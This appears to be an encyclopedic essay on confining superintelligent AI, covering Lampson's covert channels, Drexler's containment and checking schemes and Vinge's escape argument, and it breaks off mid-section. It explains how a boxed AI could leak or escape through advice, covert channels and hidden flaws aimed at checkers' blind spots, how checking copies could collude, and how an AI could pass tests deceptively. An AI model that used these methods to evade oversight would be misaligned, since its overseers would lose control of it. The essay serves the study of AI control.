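# Confining a superintelligent machine: Drexler's proposal, Vinge's objection and the evidence since

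## What it means to confine a thinking machine

Confining a thinking machine means restricting what it can reach and what it can send, so that people decide what leaves it. Confinement is also called "boxing" or "containment", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. Most writing on the subject concerns a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Such a machine might find cures that have escaped human researchers, but it might also do enormous damage if its goals differed from those of its builders. The hope is that confinement would let people get the cures without the damage. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought this could work. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in 1993 that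 no confinement would hold.

Developers already run AI agents (programs that write and execute code on a user's behalf) inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments for untrusted software. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one such sandbox for a programmer's own computer. As of October 2026, there is no agreement that any existing system is a superintelligence.

### Good's proviso

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough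 to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favored building such a machine rather than warning against it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

The proviso is strange because the instructions for controlling the machine are supposed to come from the machine itself. People could rely on them only if the machine were already docile; otherwise they would be worthless or a trap. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's passage and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He describes Drexler's proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution", with rules or physical confinement around it so that people can examine its results and use them safely. Physical confinement, at least, does not require people to trust that the machine is docile.

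An older and simpler idea is to pull the plug. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, accept that this works on present software but think it a mistake to assume that it always will, since a machine that understands its situation can look for ways round the switch. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person across most mental tasks.) Containment, as they define it, is largely the problem of keeping the switch effective, which means stopping the machine from tampering with its surroundings and making sure that what its developers observe during a test is what really happened.

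### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security already had a confinement problem twenty years before Vinge wrote, but it concerned ordinary programs. Butler Lampson of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center considered a customer who wants to use a program that belongs to somebody else. A program that calculates taxes, for example, needs the customer's income figures, and its owner might want to see them too.

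Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, lists two ways a program can harm its customer even when it has no unauthorized access to anything. It may do its job badly, or it may leak the customer's data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no trace. The confinement problem is to constrain the program so that it cannot leak. Lampson required this of every confined program, but did not require that every program still run properly under the constraints.

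A program would certainly be confined if it could not call any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and dismissed it as "quite impractical". Ordinary programs depend constantly on the operating system for files, memory and processor time, and each of those services can carry a message. A program might write the data into a file for the program's owner to collect later. It might also use file locks. If the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open, the confined program can open and close a file in a pattern that spells out a message, one bit at a time, to an accomplice who keeps trying to open the same file.

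Lampson sorted the escape routes into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage covers cases like the file and the lock, where the program changes something that an outsider can read. A legitimate channel is an output that the program is meant to have. His example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see, and the amount charged can encode some of the customer's data. Restricting the form of the bill can cut that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

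A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. The program might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same computer could read the message from changes in the computer's performance. This would be slow and noisy, but information theory supplies encodings that get a message through reliably however faint the effect is, as long as it is not zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written widely on confining AI, gives a more physical example in *The AI containment problem*, where he points out that a machine with control of its own cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. The timing of events can also carry information, which is why Shmatikov's lecture notes, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give timing channels their own entry.

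According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there may be no bug to fix. In 1973, writing about programs with no intelligence, Lampson proposed that the customer specify in advance everything outsiders can observe, and that the operating system make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk activity. If every run takes exactly an hour and costs exactly ten dollars, outsiders learn nothing from the time or the bill, but a job that needed two minutes now takes an hour. Lampson conceded that enforcement may use a lot of resources, and suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might only limit how much information a covert channel can carry. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even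 moderate complexity.

### When the program is cleverer than its keepers

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to define an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol that he said might delay the harm. Babcock and his co-authors call containing an AGI a special case of dealing with untrusted code. That seems right but incomplete, because several of Lampson's assumptions no longer hold for an AGI.

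In Lampson's example, a human owner plans the leak, writes it into the program and waits outside to decode it. An intelligent machine can devise its own way out, even without any wish to be free. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable machine trained only to get high scores at the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. The machine would have no reason to treat these bugs as cheating, because they are part of its environment, and it could use them to write an enormous number into the score. It might reach a still higher number by breaking out of the game into the software that runs it, and then out of that software onto the server.

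The danger to the customer also changes. In Lampson's set-up the danger is that data will reach the wrong person, and the answer that the customer receives is at worst incorrect. He set bad answers aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and because a dissatisfied customer would have the wrong outputs as proof. But the customer can use that proof only if they can tell that the outputs are wrong. People would consult a superintelligence mainly on questions they cannot answer themselves, and its answers might mislead them or talk them into something. So the legitimate channel also needs guarding, and most proposals put a gatekeeper there, a person who reads the machine's output and decides what to do with it.

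It is also hard to find out what sort of machine is in the box. Babcock and his co-authors argue that a machine that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. They therefore want the container to protect the logs and the monitoring equipment as well as the exits, and they note that disconnecting the machine from the internet protects neither the logs nor the equipment. They also see a circularity like Good's: the tests that would show whether the machine is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

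### Three conditions for a useful box

For a box to deliver what its defenders hope for, three things have to be true at the same time:

1. The box is sealed: nothing gets out except by the permitted channel.
2. The output is safe: people can use what does get out without coming to harm.
3. The output is useful: enough gets out to be worth having.

It is easy to seal a machine that doesn't have to be useful, for example by switching it off and burying it in concrete. A machine with an open internet connection may be extremely useful, but it isn't sealed. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes at second hand, judged that a truly leakproof system, one that lets no information out at all, "is impossible, or at least pointless". "Pointless" refers to the system's usefulness, so that objection would stand even if engineers could seal the system completely.

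Suppose a confined machine is asked to design a drug for a disease that human chemists have failed to treat, and it can reply only with a text file of any length. It can send the structure of a molecule, a method for making it and an explanation of why it works. That is about as useful as an answer can be, but it would be hard to use safely. The molecule might cure the disease and cause some other harm ten years later, which a two-year trial would miss, and the explanation might be designed to win its readers over. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on oracles (machines allowed only to answer questions), warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside.

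So the keepers restrict the machine's answers. The chemists list a million candidate molecules, and the machine may answer only yes or no to questions about the list. Each answer carries at most one bit. Twenty answers are enough to single out one molecule, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and twenty bits leave very little room for persuasion. But the drug now has to be one that the chemists had already thought of, which removes much of the reason for asking. The machine also can't explain its choice, so the chemists lose one means of checking it. The poison pill is still possible, because if the list contains a molecule with a delayed harmful effect, the machine can pick it out with twenty bits as easily as a good one. The oracle paper makes the general point that shorter answers slow down an attempt at manipulation but do not prevent the machine from steering people through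 the content of its answers.

Tighter confinement can also make the machine less useful. A machine designing drugs would benefit from databases, laboratory instruments and results from earlier patients, but each of these is a connection through which something might get out. Without them, the machine has to rely on what it knew when it was sealed off, and its molecule is more likely to fail in patients. Makers of present-day sandboxes face a milder form of this conflict. The agents that *Sandlock* is meant to hold need to reach AI services, software libraries and documentation, while the sandbox has to stop them from sending data to an attacker. Its designers do not try to stop leaks through side channels, which are closely related to Lampson's covert channels. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, likewise notes that sandboxing can make systems less efficient, so developers have to trade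 safety against usability.

Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens the developer. An off-button within reach is "light", and measures that noticeably slow the work are "medium". Limiting the machine to a few multiple-choice answers is "heavy". They consider this effective against a machine that might talk its way out, but say it would severely hamper the machine's usefulness. How much usefulness a box can lose depends on what it is for. In their later guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agree with Vinge that containment is no long-term solution, and want to use it to test machines during development. A box used for testing only has to produce trustworthy evidence about the machine, so it can lose more usefulness than a box meant to supply the world with medicines.

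### Walls and rules, speed and quality

Vinge's phrase "rules or physical confinement" covers two different kinds of restraint. Physical confinement means hardware, walls and limited data links, and it is supposed to work whatever the machine's goals are. The oracle paper suggests a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker around it, and no moving parts under the machine's control. It recommends crude measures over sophisticated ones because a machine might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but cannot break down a wall without limbs. This is a fair objection to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could escape any confinement.

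Built-in rules are limits placed in the machine's own mind, like the Laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. A rule that the machine must answer truthfully would help make its output safe, if the machine really followed it, whereas walls have no effect on whether its answers are honest. Such rules are hard to state, because code can do exactly what programmers wrote without doing what they meant. Even "stay in the box" requires a definition of what has to stay there. According to the oracle paper, that definition would have to cover the program, every copy of it, slightly changed copies, other code that behaves in a similar way, and any collection of smaller programs that together do what the original did.

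"Far more intelligent" is ambiguous too. It can mean what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs much faster than a human one. At a million times human speed, a figure Vinge used, the machine gets more than eleven days of thought for each second that passes outside, and about 114 years for each hour. It can also mean strong superhumanity, a qualitatively better mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

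Whoever owns the hardware can pause a fast mind or run it slowly, and patient people could in principle follow its reasoning step by step, though they would give up much of the speed that made it worth building. But extra time may not help at all against a strongly superhuman mind, if its reasoning is as far beyond theirs as a chemist's is beyond a dog's. Vinge believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, yet his example against physical confinement requires only a fast mind.

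## Drexler's case that advanced machines can be made safe to use

Vinge cites *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) for Drexler's view, a book mostly about very small machines. In it, Drexler predicted that engineers would build assemblers, molecule-sized machines that put objects together atom by atom. An assembler that can copy itself is a replicator, and Drexler feared that a single replicator of the wrong kind could cause a disaster if it got loose. Writers had worried about runaway self-copying machines since the 1910s, but according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his book contained the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones. Drexler also expected advanced AI, and he thought people could not stop either technology and would have to learn to live with both.

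In the book, Drexler gives a detailed design for a sealed box to hold molecular machines. He also argues that people can build trustworthy AI, but this argument does not involve a box.

### The sealed assembler laboratory

In chapter 11, where the box appears, Drexler thought simple replicators would be easy to contain, because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. Their builders could weaken them further, for example by adding a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or by making them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. For everyday use he proposed limited assemblers, which make only what their makers programmed them to make. Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely, and would use those inside sealed laboratories.

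Each laboratory is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a home computer. The user sees a molecular simulation on the screen and moves a simulated arm with a joystick, while a real arm inside the laboratory makes the same movements with real molecules. The work space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. A layer of sensors surrounds it, followed outward by a small shell, a demolition charge, insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and another layer of sensors. If anything punctures either sensor layer, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and destroys whatever is inside, while the diamond shell holds in the pressure.

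The laboratory lets out information but no dangerous device. A hobbyist can build a voracious replicator inside it and watch what happens without the replicator escaping. When a design looks useful, the public reviews its safety before anyone programs limited assemblers to make it outside. Drexler thought this pause between design and release would help people avoid deadly surprises.

Such a laboratory would be sealed and useful, and the review is supposed to make its output safe. This is possible because the danger is a physical object, while the benefit is a design, which can be sent out over a wire. With a confined AI, both the danger and the benefit are information. A laboratory on Drexler's plan would contain the AI's hardware, which is hardly the worry, and send out its arguments and molecular designs.

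Even with assemblers, the benefits can't be completely separated from the dangers. The design of a dangerous replicator can leave the laboratory as easily as the design of a machine that repairs cells. The dangerous design does no harm while nobody outside has a freely programmable assembler to build from it, but Drexler expected other groups to develop such assemblers eventually. He regarded his precautions as ways for a "leading force" (whoever gets assemblers first) to gain time.

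Drexler also wrote that keeping thieves away from assemblers would be much harder than keeping replicators in, because thieves are intelligent opponents. He thought that no fixed wall would withstand "large-scale, organized malice" in the long run. He wanted "active shields" instead, automated defenses that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt down germs. He was writing about people attacking from outside, not about a captive machine. Still, his confidence in the sealed laboratory depends on its contents being stupid, so it gives little support to sealing up a superintelligence.

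### Machines that check one another

It seemed to Drexler that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards", by building in checks. In a human mind, he argued, some parts make shaky guesses and others reject most of the bad ones, and the parts that reject actions on ethical grounds amount to a conscience. An AI with many parts could have redundancy, with several parts doing the same job, and design diversity, with those parts built differently so that they don't all fail in the same way. He also took up a suggestion by William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that AI programs should imitate the scientific community, in which critics reject bad proposals. He added that a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts.

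Drexler applied the same principle to whole machines. He expected people to set intelligent machines to check one another, just as constitutions divide a government's power among institutions that restrain one another.

The tactics in chapter 11 and the strategy in chapter 12 include no proposal to confine an AI, and so differ from the "rules or physical confinement" of Vinge's summary. The closest they come is a plan to develop active shields through a contest, in which automated engineering systems would compete alongside hobbyists and computer hackers, using sealed laboratories as the playing field. The laboratories would contain the replicators and shields that the contestants build, but Drexler does not suggest confining the contestants themselves.

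Vinge's phrase describes the assembler laboratory rather well, so he may have extended the idea to AI himself. He may also have known of ideas that Drexler had not published. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled that around 1990 he had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler put it off.

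Vinge's summary also describes people examining the machine's results, and this does have a counterpart in the book. In chapter 13, Drexler lists "Can we trust this AI system?" among the technical disputes that society will have to settle, and he proposes settling them with a fact forum, a procedure based on an idea of Arthur Kantrowitz's. Each side states what it sees as the key facts, in order of importance. A referee then leads the two sides through argument and cross-examination to find statements that both accept. Where they still disagree, a technical panel approved by both sides writes an opinion on what is known and what remains uncertain. The forum does not recommend policies.

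A panel could work well for a question like how likely a reactor is to melt down, where good panelists can follow the specialists. Drexler insisted that the panelists be technically competent, but there may be nobody competent to judge a superintelligent machine's design. Machines could argue each side, which might help the panel a good deal, but the panel would then be relying on machines to catch other machines' mistakes.

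### Technical AI and social AI

Drexler thought that different kinds of advanced AI would pose different dangers. In chapter 5 he distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world and leads toward automated engineering and science, from social AI, which deals with human minds and leads toward machines that can pass for people in conversation. He wrote in chapter 11 that a system that mimics a person may need to be like a person, but that an automated engineering system probably doesn't.

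Drexler's example is a proposal called Agora, in which many independent programs sell services to one another. One program might suggest a change to a design and another might analyze it. Most would be simple and specialized, but their trading could produce excellent designs about as mindlessly as evolution produces organisms. Many people would write the programs and many machines would run them, so Drexler thought no group could easily seize the system and abuse it.

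In an endnote to chapter 5 of his 1986 book about nanotechnology, Drexler warned that a social AI might scheme and might persuade people to give it more ability. Researchers have since begun to measure how well machines persuade. The note suggests that Drexler was most optimistic about technical AI. People who want a drug or a bridge can use a machine with knowledge of chemistry or mechanics that has never learned how to persuade a chemist or an engineer.

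Technical and social AI are hard to keep apart. People have to tell an engineering system what to build and understand its answer, and both are easier in ordinary language. A machine that designs drugs for depression needs a lot of information about how chemicals change people's moods. Present-day language models are both technical and social, because they learn engineering and conversation from the same body of text.

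### How much five checkers can catch

Redundant checks can make an inspection very reliable even when each checker is mediocre, provided the checkers miss flaws independently. Suppose that one AI designs a medical implant and five others inspect it for dangerous flaws, each missing 10% of them. Any of the five can block the design, so a flaw gets through only if all five miss it. The chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

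If 1% of flaws fall into a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks, the chance that a flaw gets through is 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00001), or about one in 100, which is a thousand times the chance without the blind spot.

| Number of checkers | Chance of a miss, all independent | Chance of a miss, with a 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 9 |
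| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

After the third checker, adding more achieves almost nothing. People have to shrink the blind spot the checkers share instead, by using checkers with different designs, different training and preferably different makers. So Drexler was right to ask for diversity as well as redundancy. Diversity is much harder to verify than the number of checkers, because to measure the blind spot people need examples of flaws that every checker misses, and they have to find them without the checkers' help.

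The veto also blocks sound designs. If each of five checkers wrongly rejects 10% of them, the group will reject 41%. A majority vote would bring that below 1%, but then even fully independent checkers would let through about one flaw in 117.

### When the designer looks for the blind spot

These figures apply to accidental flaws. A designer that wanted a dangerous implant to pass would deliberately put the flaw in the checkers' blind spot. If it knew where the blind spot was, every such design would pass all five checkers.

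If the designer had to guess, each attempt would have about a one in 100 chance of succeeding, and there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of 69 attempts would succeed. Against five independent checkers with no shared blind spot, the chance of any of 69 attempts succeeding would be less than one in 1,000. The keepers could keep the total risk near one in 100 by shutting the designer down the first time a checker caught something. But honest designers also make mistakes, and keepers who shut down every designer that made one would soon have none left. If they instead sent designs back with an explanation of what was wrong, they would teach the designer what the checkers look for.

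The checkers might also collude, approving a design that they know to be dangerous. If any checker can veto a design, all five have to take part, whereas three are enough under a majority vote. This is because a single honest checker with a veto still catches 90% of flaws. Collusion may not require secret messages. If the designer and the checkers are copies of one system, each might work out separately what a cooperating copy would do.

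In 1986 Drexler argued from precedent. Cells defend themselves against viruses, police forces fight criminals, and courts check the power of other institutions. In each conflict, he argued, the two sides are similar systems, so the attacker has no obvious advantage, and the defender has prepared positions, local knowledge and allies. He made this argument mainly for active shields, but added that the way institutions control one another suggests that AI systems can do the same.

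Drexler conceded that failures had been common in these conflicts. That matters a great deal for a superintelligence, because a check on one might have to work every time, whereas a species survives when an infection kills some of its members and a legal system survives wrong verdicts. The precedents also do not settle the question of collusion, since they include many corrupt police forces. But they count against the idea that intelligent attackers always win, and they recast the problem as a contest between machines of similar ability. People would not have to outwit the designing machine themselves, though they would have to know which of the checking machines to believe.

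### Keeping the machine ignorant

Drexler's 2015 report gives a different answer, which is to limit what the machines know before anybody has reason to fear them. He wrote it for a hard case in which AI systems can improve themselves rapidly, nobody can tell what is going on inside them, competition ensures that people will use them anyway, and there is no full solution to the problem of controlling them. He hoped this interim measure would give people time to study the problem and even let them use superintelligent problem-solving on it. He hoped to get from narrow tools the kind of help that Good had wanted from the machine itself, which was to explain how to control it.

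The proposal starts from an AI that can rewrite another AI to make it better. "Better" usually means smarter, but people can choose another measure, and Drexler chose size. They tell the system to rewrite itself as the smallest program that can still learn. In symbols, the aim is to

minimize L(P), subject to S(P) ≥ s,

where L(P) is the length of the program P, S(P) is its score on a broad range of tests taken after suitable teaching, and s is the pass mark. This is a slight simplification, because the system can deliver only the smallest such program that it manages to construct. Drexler called the process distillation, and "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length.

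Facts take up space, and teachers can supply them later, so the smallest program will leave them out. Drexler's favorite example is vocabulary. Infants have a general ability to learn language before they know any words, but no learner, however intelligent, could work out the vocabulary of Chinese or English from first principles. Nor could it work out most of biology or any detailed plan about the outside world, since such a plan has to contain facts about the world. The smallest program will therefore contain roughly mathematics, logic and a powerful ability to learn.

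Suppose engineers want a hypersonic aircraft, one of Drexler's examples. They take a copy of the distilled learner and teach it structures, heat and aerodynamics. They leave out language, politics and geophysics, and they record everything that goes in, which Drexler called knowledge metering. The machine accepts only engineering specifications and returns only engineering results. After each job, the engineers go back to a copy stored before it began, so the machine doesn't accumulate anything it learns from its tasks. They can also distill it a second time, after teaching, to remove its ability to learn.

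For larger problems, Drexler would link several specialists through fixed interfaces and add another to translate between them and the human users. This translator could discuss the task in a restricted part of ordinary language. It seems to be the most exposed part of the scheme because it has to know something about people, but it doesn't have to know how to design aircraft.

This scheme is closer to Vinge's summary than anything in the 1986 chapters on tactics and strategy, although it needs neither thick walls nor a rule like Asimov's. The machine's keepers restrict the information that goes in as well as what comes out. A machine that has no information about human beings would have difficulty planning to deceive them. The scheme also makes collusion harder, because specialist machines that keep no memory of past jobs and exchange only engineering specifications have little chance to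 reach an understanding with one another.

Drexler considered the objection that an AI might hide a plan inside parts of the program that are needed for its work. He replied that the distilling system could replace those parts with new, compact ones that do the same job, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to throw it away. But the distilling system is itself a superintelligence, and in his hard case people can't see inside it. If it is the one hiding the plan, it has no reason to remove the plan.

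To deal with the risk that a designer system would search for blind spots in its checkers, Drexler assumed that the ability to improve recursively comes before any strong and dangerous agency, or at least that people can make it come first by returning to an early, harmless version and developing it along another path. He wanted to apply the controls in what he called a "non-adversarial context". If that works, no such designer ever exists, and the checkers only have to catch accidents. Most of the optimism in Drexler's report depends on this assumption. It could fail if dangerous aims appeared earlier than expected, or if people misjudged which early version was harmless, which they might easily do with systems they can't see into.

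Drexler acknowledged two further problems. A clever learner can infer facts that nobody taught it, and when it works with informal knowledge about the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much it can infer. People might also combine safe specialist systems into a risky one.

Keeping a machine ignorant also limits its usefulness more in some fields than in others. A theorem prover needs no knowledge of people, but the machine that designs drugs needs to know a great deal of human biology, which in principle is enough to design a poisonous drug. Distillation makes the machine less likely to have any reason to do so, but the chemists still have to test its molecules.

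### Services instead of a mind

By the end of the decade, Drexler had moved from asking how to restrain a superintelligent mind to asking whether advanced AI would take the form of a mind at all. In a talk titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people should stop extrapolating from human thinking now that they had real AI systems to study. In the book-length report of the same name that followed, Drexler (2019) called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. According to its abstract, earlier studies had typically pictured superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent pursuing a goal, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Drexler proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and at the tasks those systems perform.

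Drexler set out his reasoning in slides for a workshop in January 2019. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. As developers automate those tasks, AI helps to produce better AI, which in turn helps to improve AI further. The result is a growing range of services, including the service of creating new services. Drexler argued in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that this last ability already amounts to general intelligence, so nobody would need a single general mind. The intelligence explosion that Good imagined could then take place in an industry, with no ultraintelligent machine at its center.

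A review titled *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* illustrates Drexler's case with a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It might know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns, but it would still be a translation app, with no goal of taking over the world or even of getting better at translating. Such a system needs little confinement. Its translations may contain mistakes, but a second translation app from another company can check for them, much as in Drexler's 1986 scheme.

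The services model strongly resembles Agora. In both, many limited systems trade services, and the market as a whole is what is highly capable. But while Drexler mainly recommended precautions in 1986 and 2015, his slides describe the services model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". To the extent that it is descriptive, the reassurance it offers depends on developers actually building AI this way. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response by a reader who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, treats the ideas as important but expresses skepticism about many of the conclusions.

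One reason for doubt is that people may want agents. Someone who wants to be richer might prefer one machine that earns money with little supervision to a catalog of excellent services that they have to combine themselves. If the services are good enough, a customer could also assemble such an agent from them. Drexler raised this danger of composition in 2015.

Language models support Drexler's case only in part. People use them as services, one task at a time, and developers use some models to check the work of others. But a single model translates, writes code and gives medical advice, and developers also sell these models as agents that pursue a goal through many steps. Developers also do not restrict what the models know, as distillation requires, but train them on an enormous range of human writing. Looking back after four years, Drexler judged that the services model fitted reality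 quite well, but admitted that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

Drexler is now at RAND Europe. In *About the Author*, he says he works there on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI, including its effects on manufacturing and international security. His recent essays appear on the site AI Prospects. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to them, warns that they are abstract and dense, and that they often implicitly challenge the usual concepts of AI.

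## Vinge's case that no confinement would hold

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The essay is about what he called the Singularity, the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and people's old ways of predicting the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

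Vinge discusses confinement in only a few sentences of the essay. Just before that, he argues that governments could not prevent the Singularity even if all of them were in deadly fear of it. He thinks every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. People who can't prevent the machine from being built might still hope to lock it up, and here he brings in Drexler. He has already rejected the idea that Good's machine would be a tool for people to use, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

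### The argument in steps

Against physical confinement, Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over a period of years, by the prisoner's own clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

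1. The machine thinks far faster than its keepers, perhaps a million times faster.
2. The keepers receive its advice through a limited channel and act on some of it.
3. Given years of its own time, the machine can devise advice that helps the keepers and also frees it when they follow it.
4. The keepers cannot reliably tell this advice from advice that only helps.
5. The machine will send such advice if it can.
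6. So physical confinement will fail if the keepers go on using the machine.

Vinge left his readers to supply steps 4 and 5, which are the easiest to doubt.

His argument against built-in rules is shorter:

1. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than versions without them.
2. People compete with one another, and competition favors the abler machine.
3. So people will develop the more dangerous versions.

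Vinge's house argument is that confinement would fail. His rules argument is that people will prefer machines without rules, which could happen even if the rules worked perfectly.

The wording differs between the published versions. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed text for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) has the prisoner come up with "a way to escape" instead of helpful advice, and the rules have to be strict enough to be "effective" instead of "safe". He also drops Asimov and the remark about Good's machine with a dose of caution. He wrote notes on this text in 2003, and *The Transhumanist Reader* printed both in 2013. That version mentions Asimov's Laws again but still has "a way to escape".

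These small changes affect the argument. A way to escape could be a flaw that the builder can fix, such as a loose window. The argument is better in the March wording, which identifies the advice as the way out. Changing "safe" to "effective" broadens the claim about rules, since a rule can bind a machine effectively and still permit something dangerous.

### Why the leak is intrinsic

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" without explaining "intrinsically", but his example of a machine that gets free by giving "helpful advice" suggests a reason. Lampson's confined program might leak data through a file lock or through changes in the computer's speed, but these are side effects that an engineer can in principle remove while the program goes on doing its job. The superintelligent machine's job is to give advice, so its keepers would make it useless if they blocked the advice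 and would give it a means of escape if they let the advice through.

Suppose the masters ask the prisoner for a better way to keep their accounts. He writes them a bookkeeping program, and they install it once they find that it works. Something he made is now running outside the house, and he did not have to pick a lock, lie or persuade anyone. The masters have to find out for themselves whether the program does anything besides bookkeeping, although they consulted him because he is better at such things than they are.

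Vinge calls confinement "impractical", which is a weaker claim than "impossible". His house argument does not rule out that a box could hold forever if nobody acted on its output.

### What a million-fold speed is worth

If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than his masters, a year for him lasts about 32 seconds for them. The table also shows how much a master can read in the same time, at 240 words a minute without a break.

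| Time outside | Time for the prisoner | Words one master can read |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 1 year | about 130 |
| 2 minutes 38 seconds | 5 years | about 600 |
| 1 hour | 114 years | about 14,000 |
| 8 hours | about 910 years | about 115,000 |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years | about 7 million |

In five of the prisoner's years, a master can read about 600 words, or roughly a page. The prisoner can spend three days choosing each word, and if he drafts a thousand words a day, he will have more than 1.8 million to pick from. But the masters still read no more in an hour than they would from a prisoner who thought at their own speed.

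He also learns about his masters very slowly. A master who types 40 words a minute can send him about 100 words in those five years. If a master takes one minute to read a message and another to answer it, the prisoner waits nearly four years for a response to a single remark. In an eight-hour shift he gets 240 such exchanges, the same number a slow prisoner would get. Even with centuries to think about the answers, he can't work out that the person at the keyboard is in debt unless something in them reveals it.

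Speed therefore gives him a long time to prepare each message, but not more messages or more knowledge of his masters. A library in the house would help by letting him study people in general, even if he learned little about his masters. More readers would also help, since a million masters reading different messages at once could take in about 600 million words in his five years. Vinge's prisoner has only limited data access, so he has neither advantage. Developers give present-day language models both, by training them on an enormous amount of human writing and having them answer many people at once.

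The house argument still holds after these calculations, though with less certainty than "little doubt" suggests. Six hundred words are enough for a short computer program or the recipe for a molecule, so a narrow channel does not rule out advice with a hidden effect. But the prisoner would have to get it right with hardly any practice on the people he hopes to fool.

### Masters who take their time

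In Vinge's example, the machine keeps running while its masters read its output. They don't have to allow this, since they own the hardware and can pause it.

Suppose his captors let the prisoner think for five years, which takes less than three minutes of their time, then stop him and give his 600 words to ten readers for a month. At 2,000 working hours a year, he has spent 10,000 hours on the message, and at 160 hours each, the readers spend 1,600 hours checking it. His advantage in hours falls from a factor of a million to about six, and a hundred readers would spend more hours than he did. The readers are also his equals in everything except speed, because he is an ordinary human mind running fast.

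Comparing hours somewhat overstates the readers' chances, because hiding a flaw can be much easier than finding one, and the readers have to catch every bad message while the prisoner needs only one to get through. But the million-fold speed advantage that makes the example so persuasive disappears once the masters pause the prisoner's thinking.

They can also restore him from a saved copy after each answer, as Drexler later proposed for his specialist machines. A prisoner who forgets every exchange can't learn about his masters over time or carry a plan from one message to the next. This can fail because people tend to build on advice they have found useful. If a later question includes an earlier answer, the prisoner gets back whatever he put into it.

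The masters can also ignore the machine's advice. If they ignore all of it, they lose the use of the machine, but to ignore only the bad advice they again have to check which advice is bad.

Masters patient enough to run the machine for only 158 seconds a month have it switched off more than 99.99% of the time, and rivals who leave the same machine running get about 16,000 times as much thought out of it. Vinge mentioned competition only when discussing built-in rules, but it applies equally to confinement. If the machine is faster than its masters but no smarter, the house argument depends on the masters being in a hurry, and competition is a good reason to expect that they will be.

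### A prisoner who knows little, or does not want to leave

Vinge asks readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, which gives the prisoner much more than speed. Readers bring a lifetime of knowledge about doors, guards and what guards want, along with a strong wish to get out, and a machine might have neither the knowledge nor the wish.

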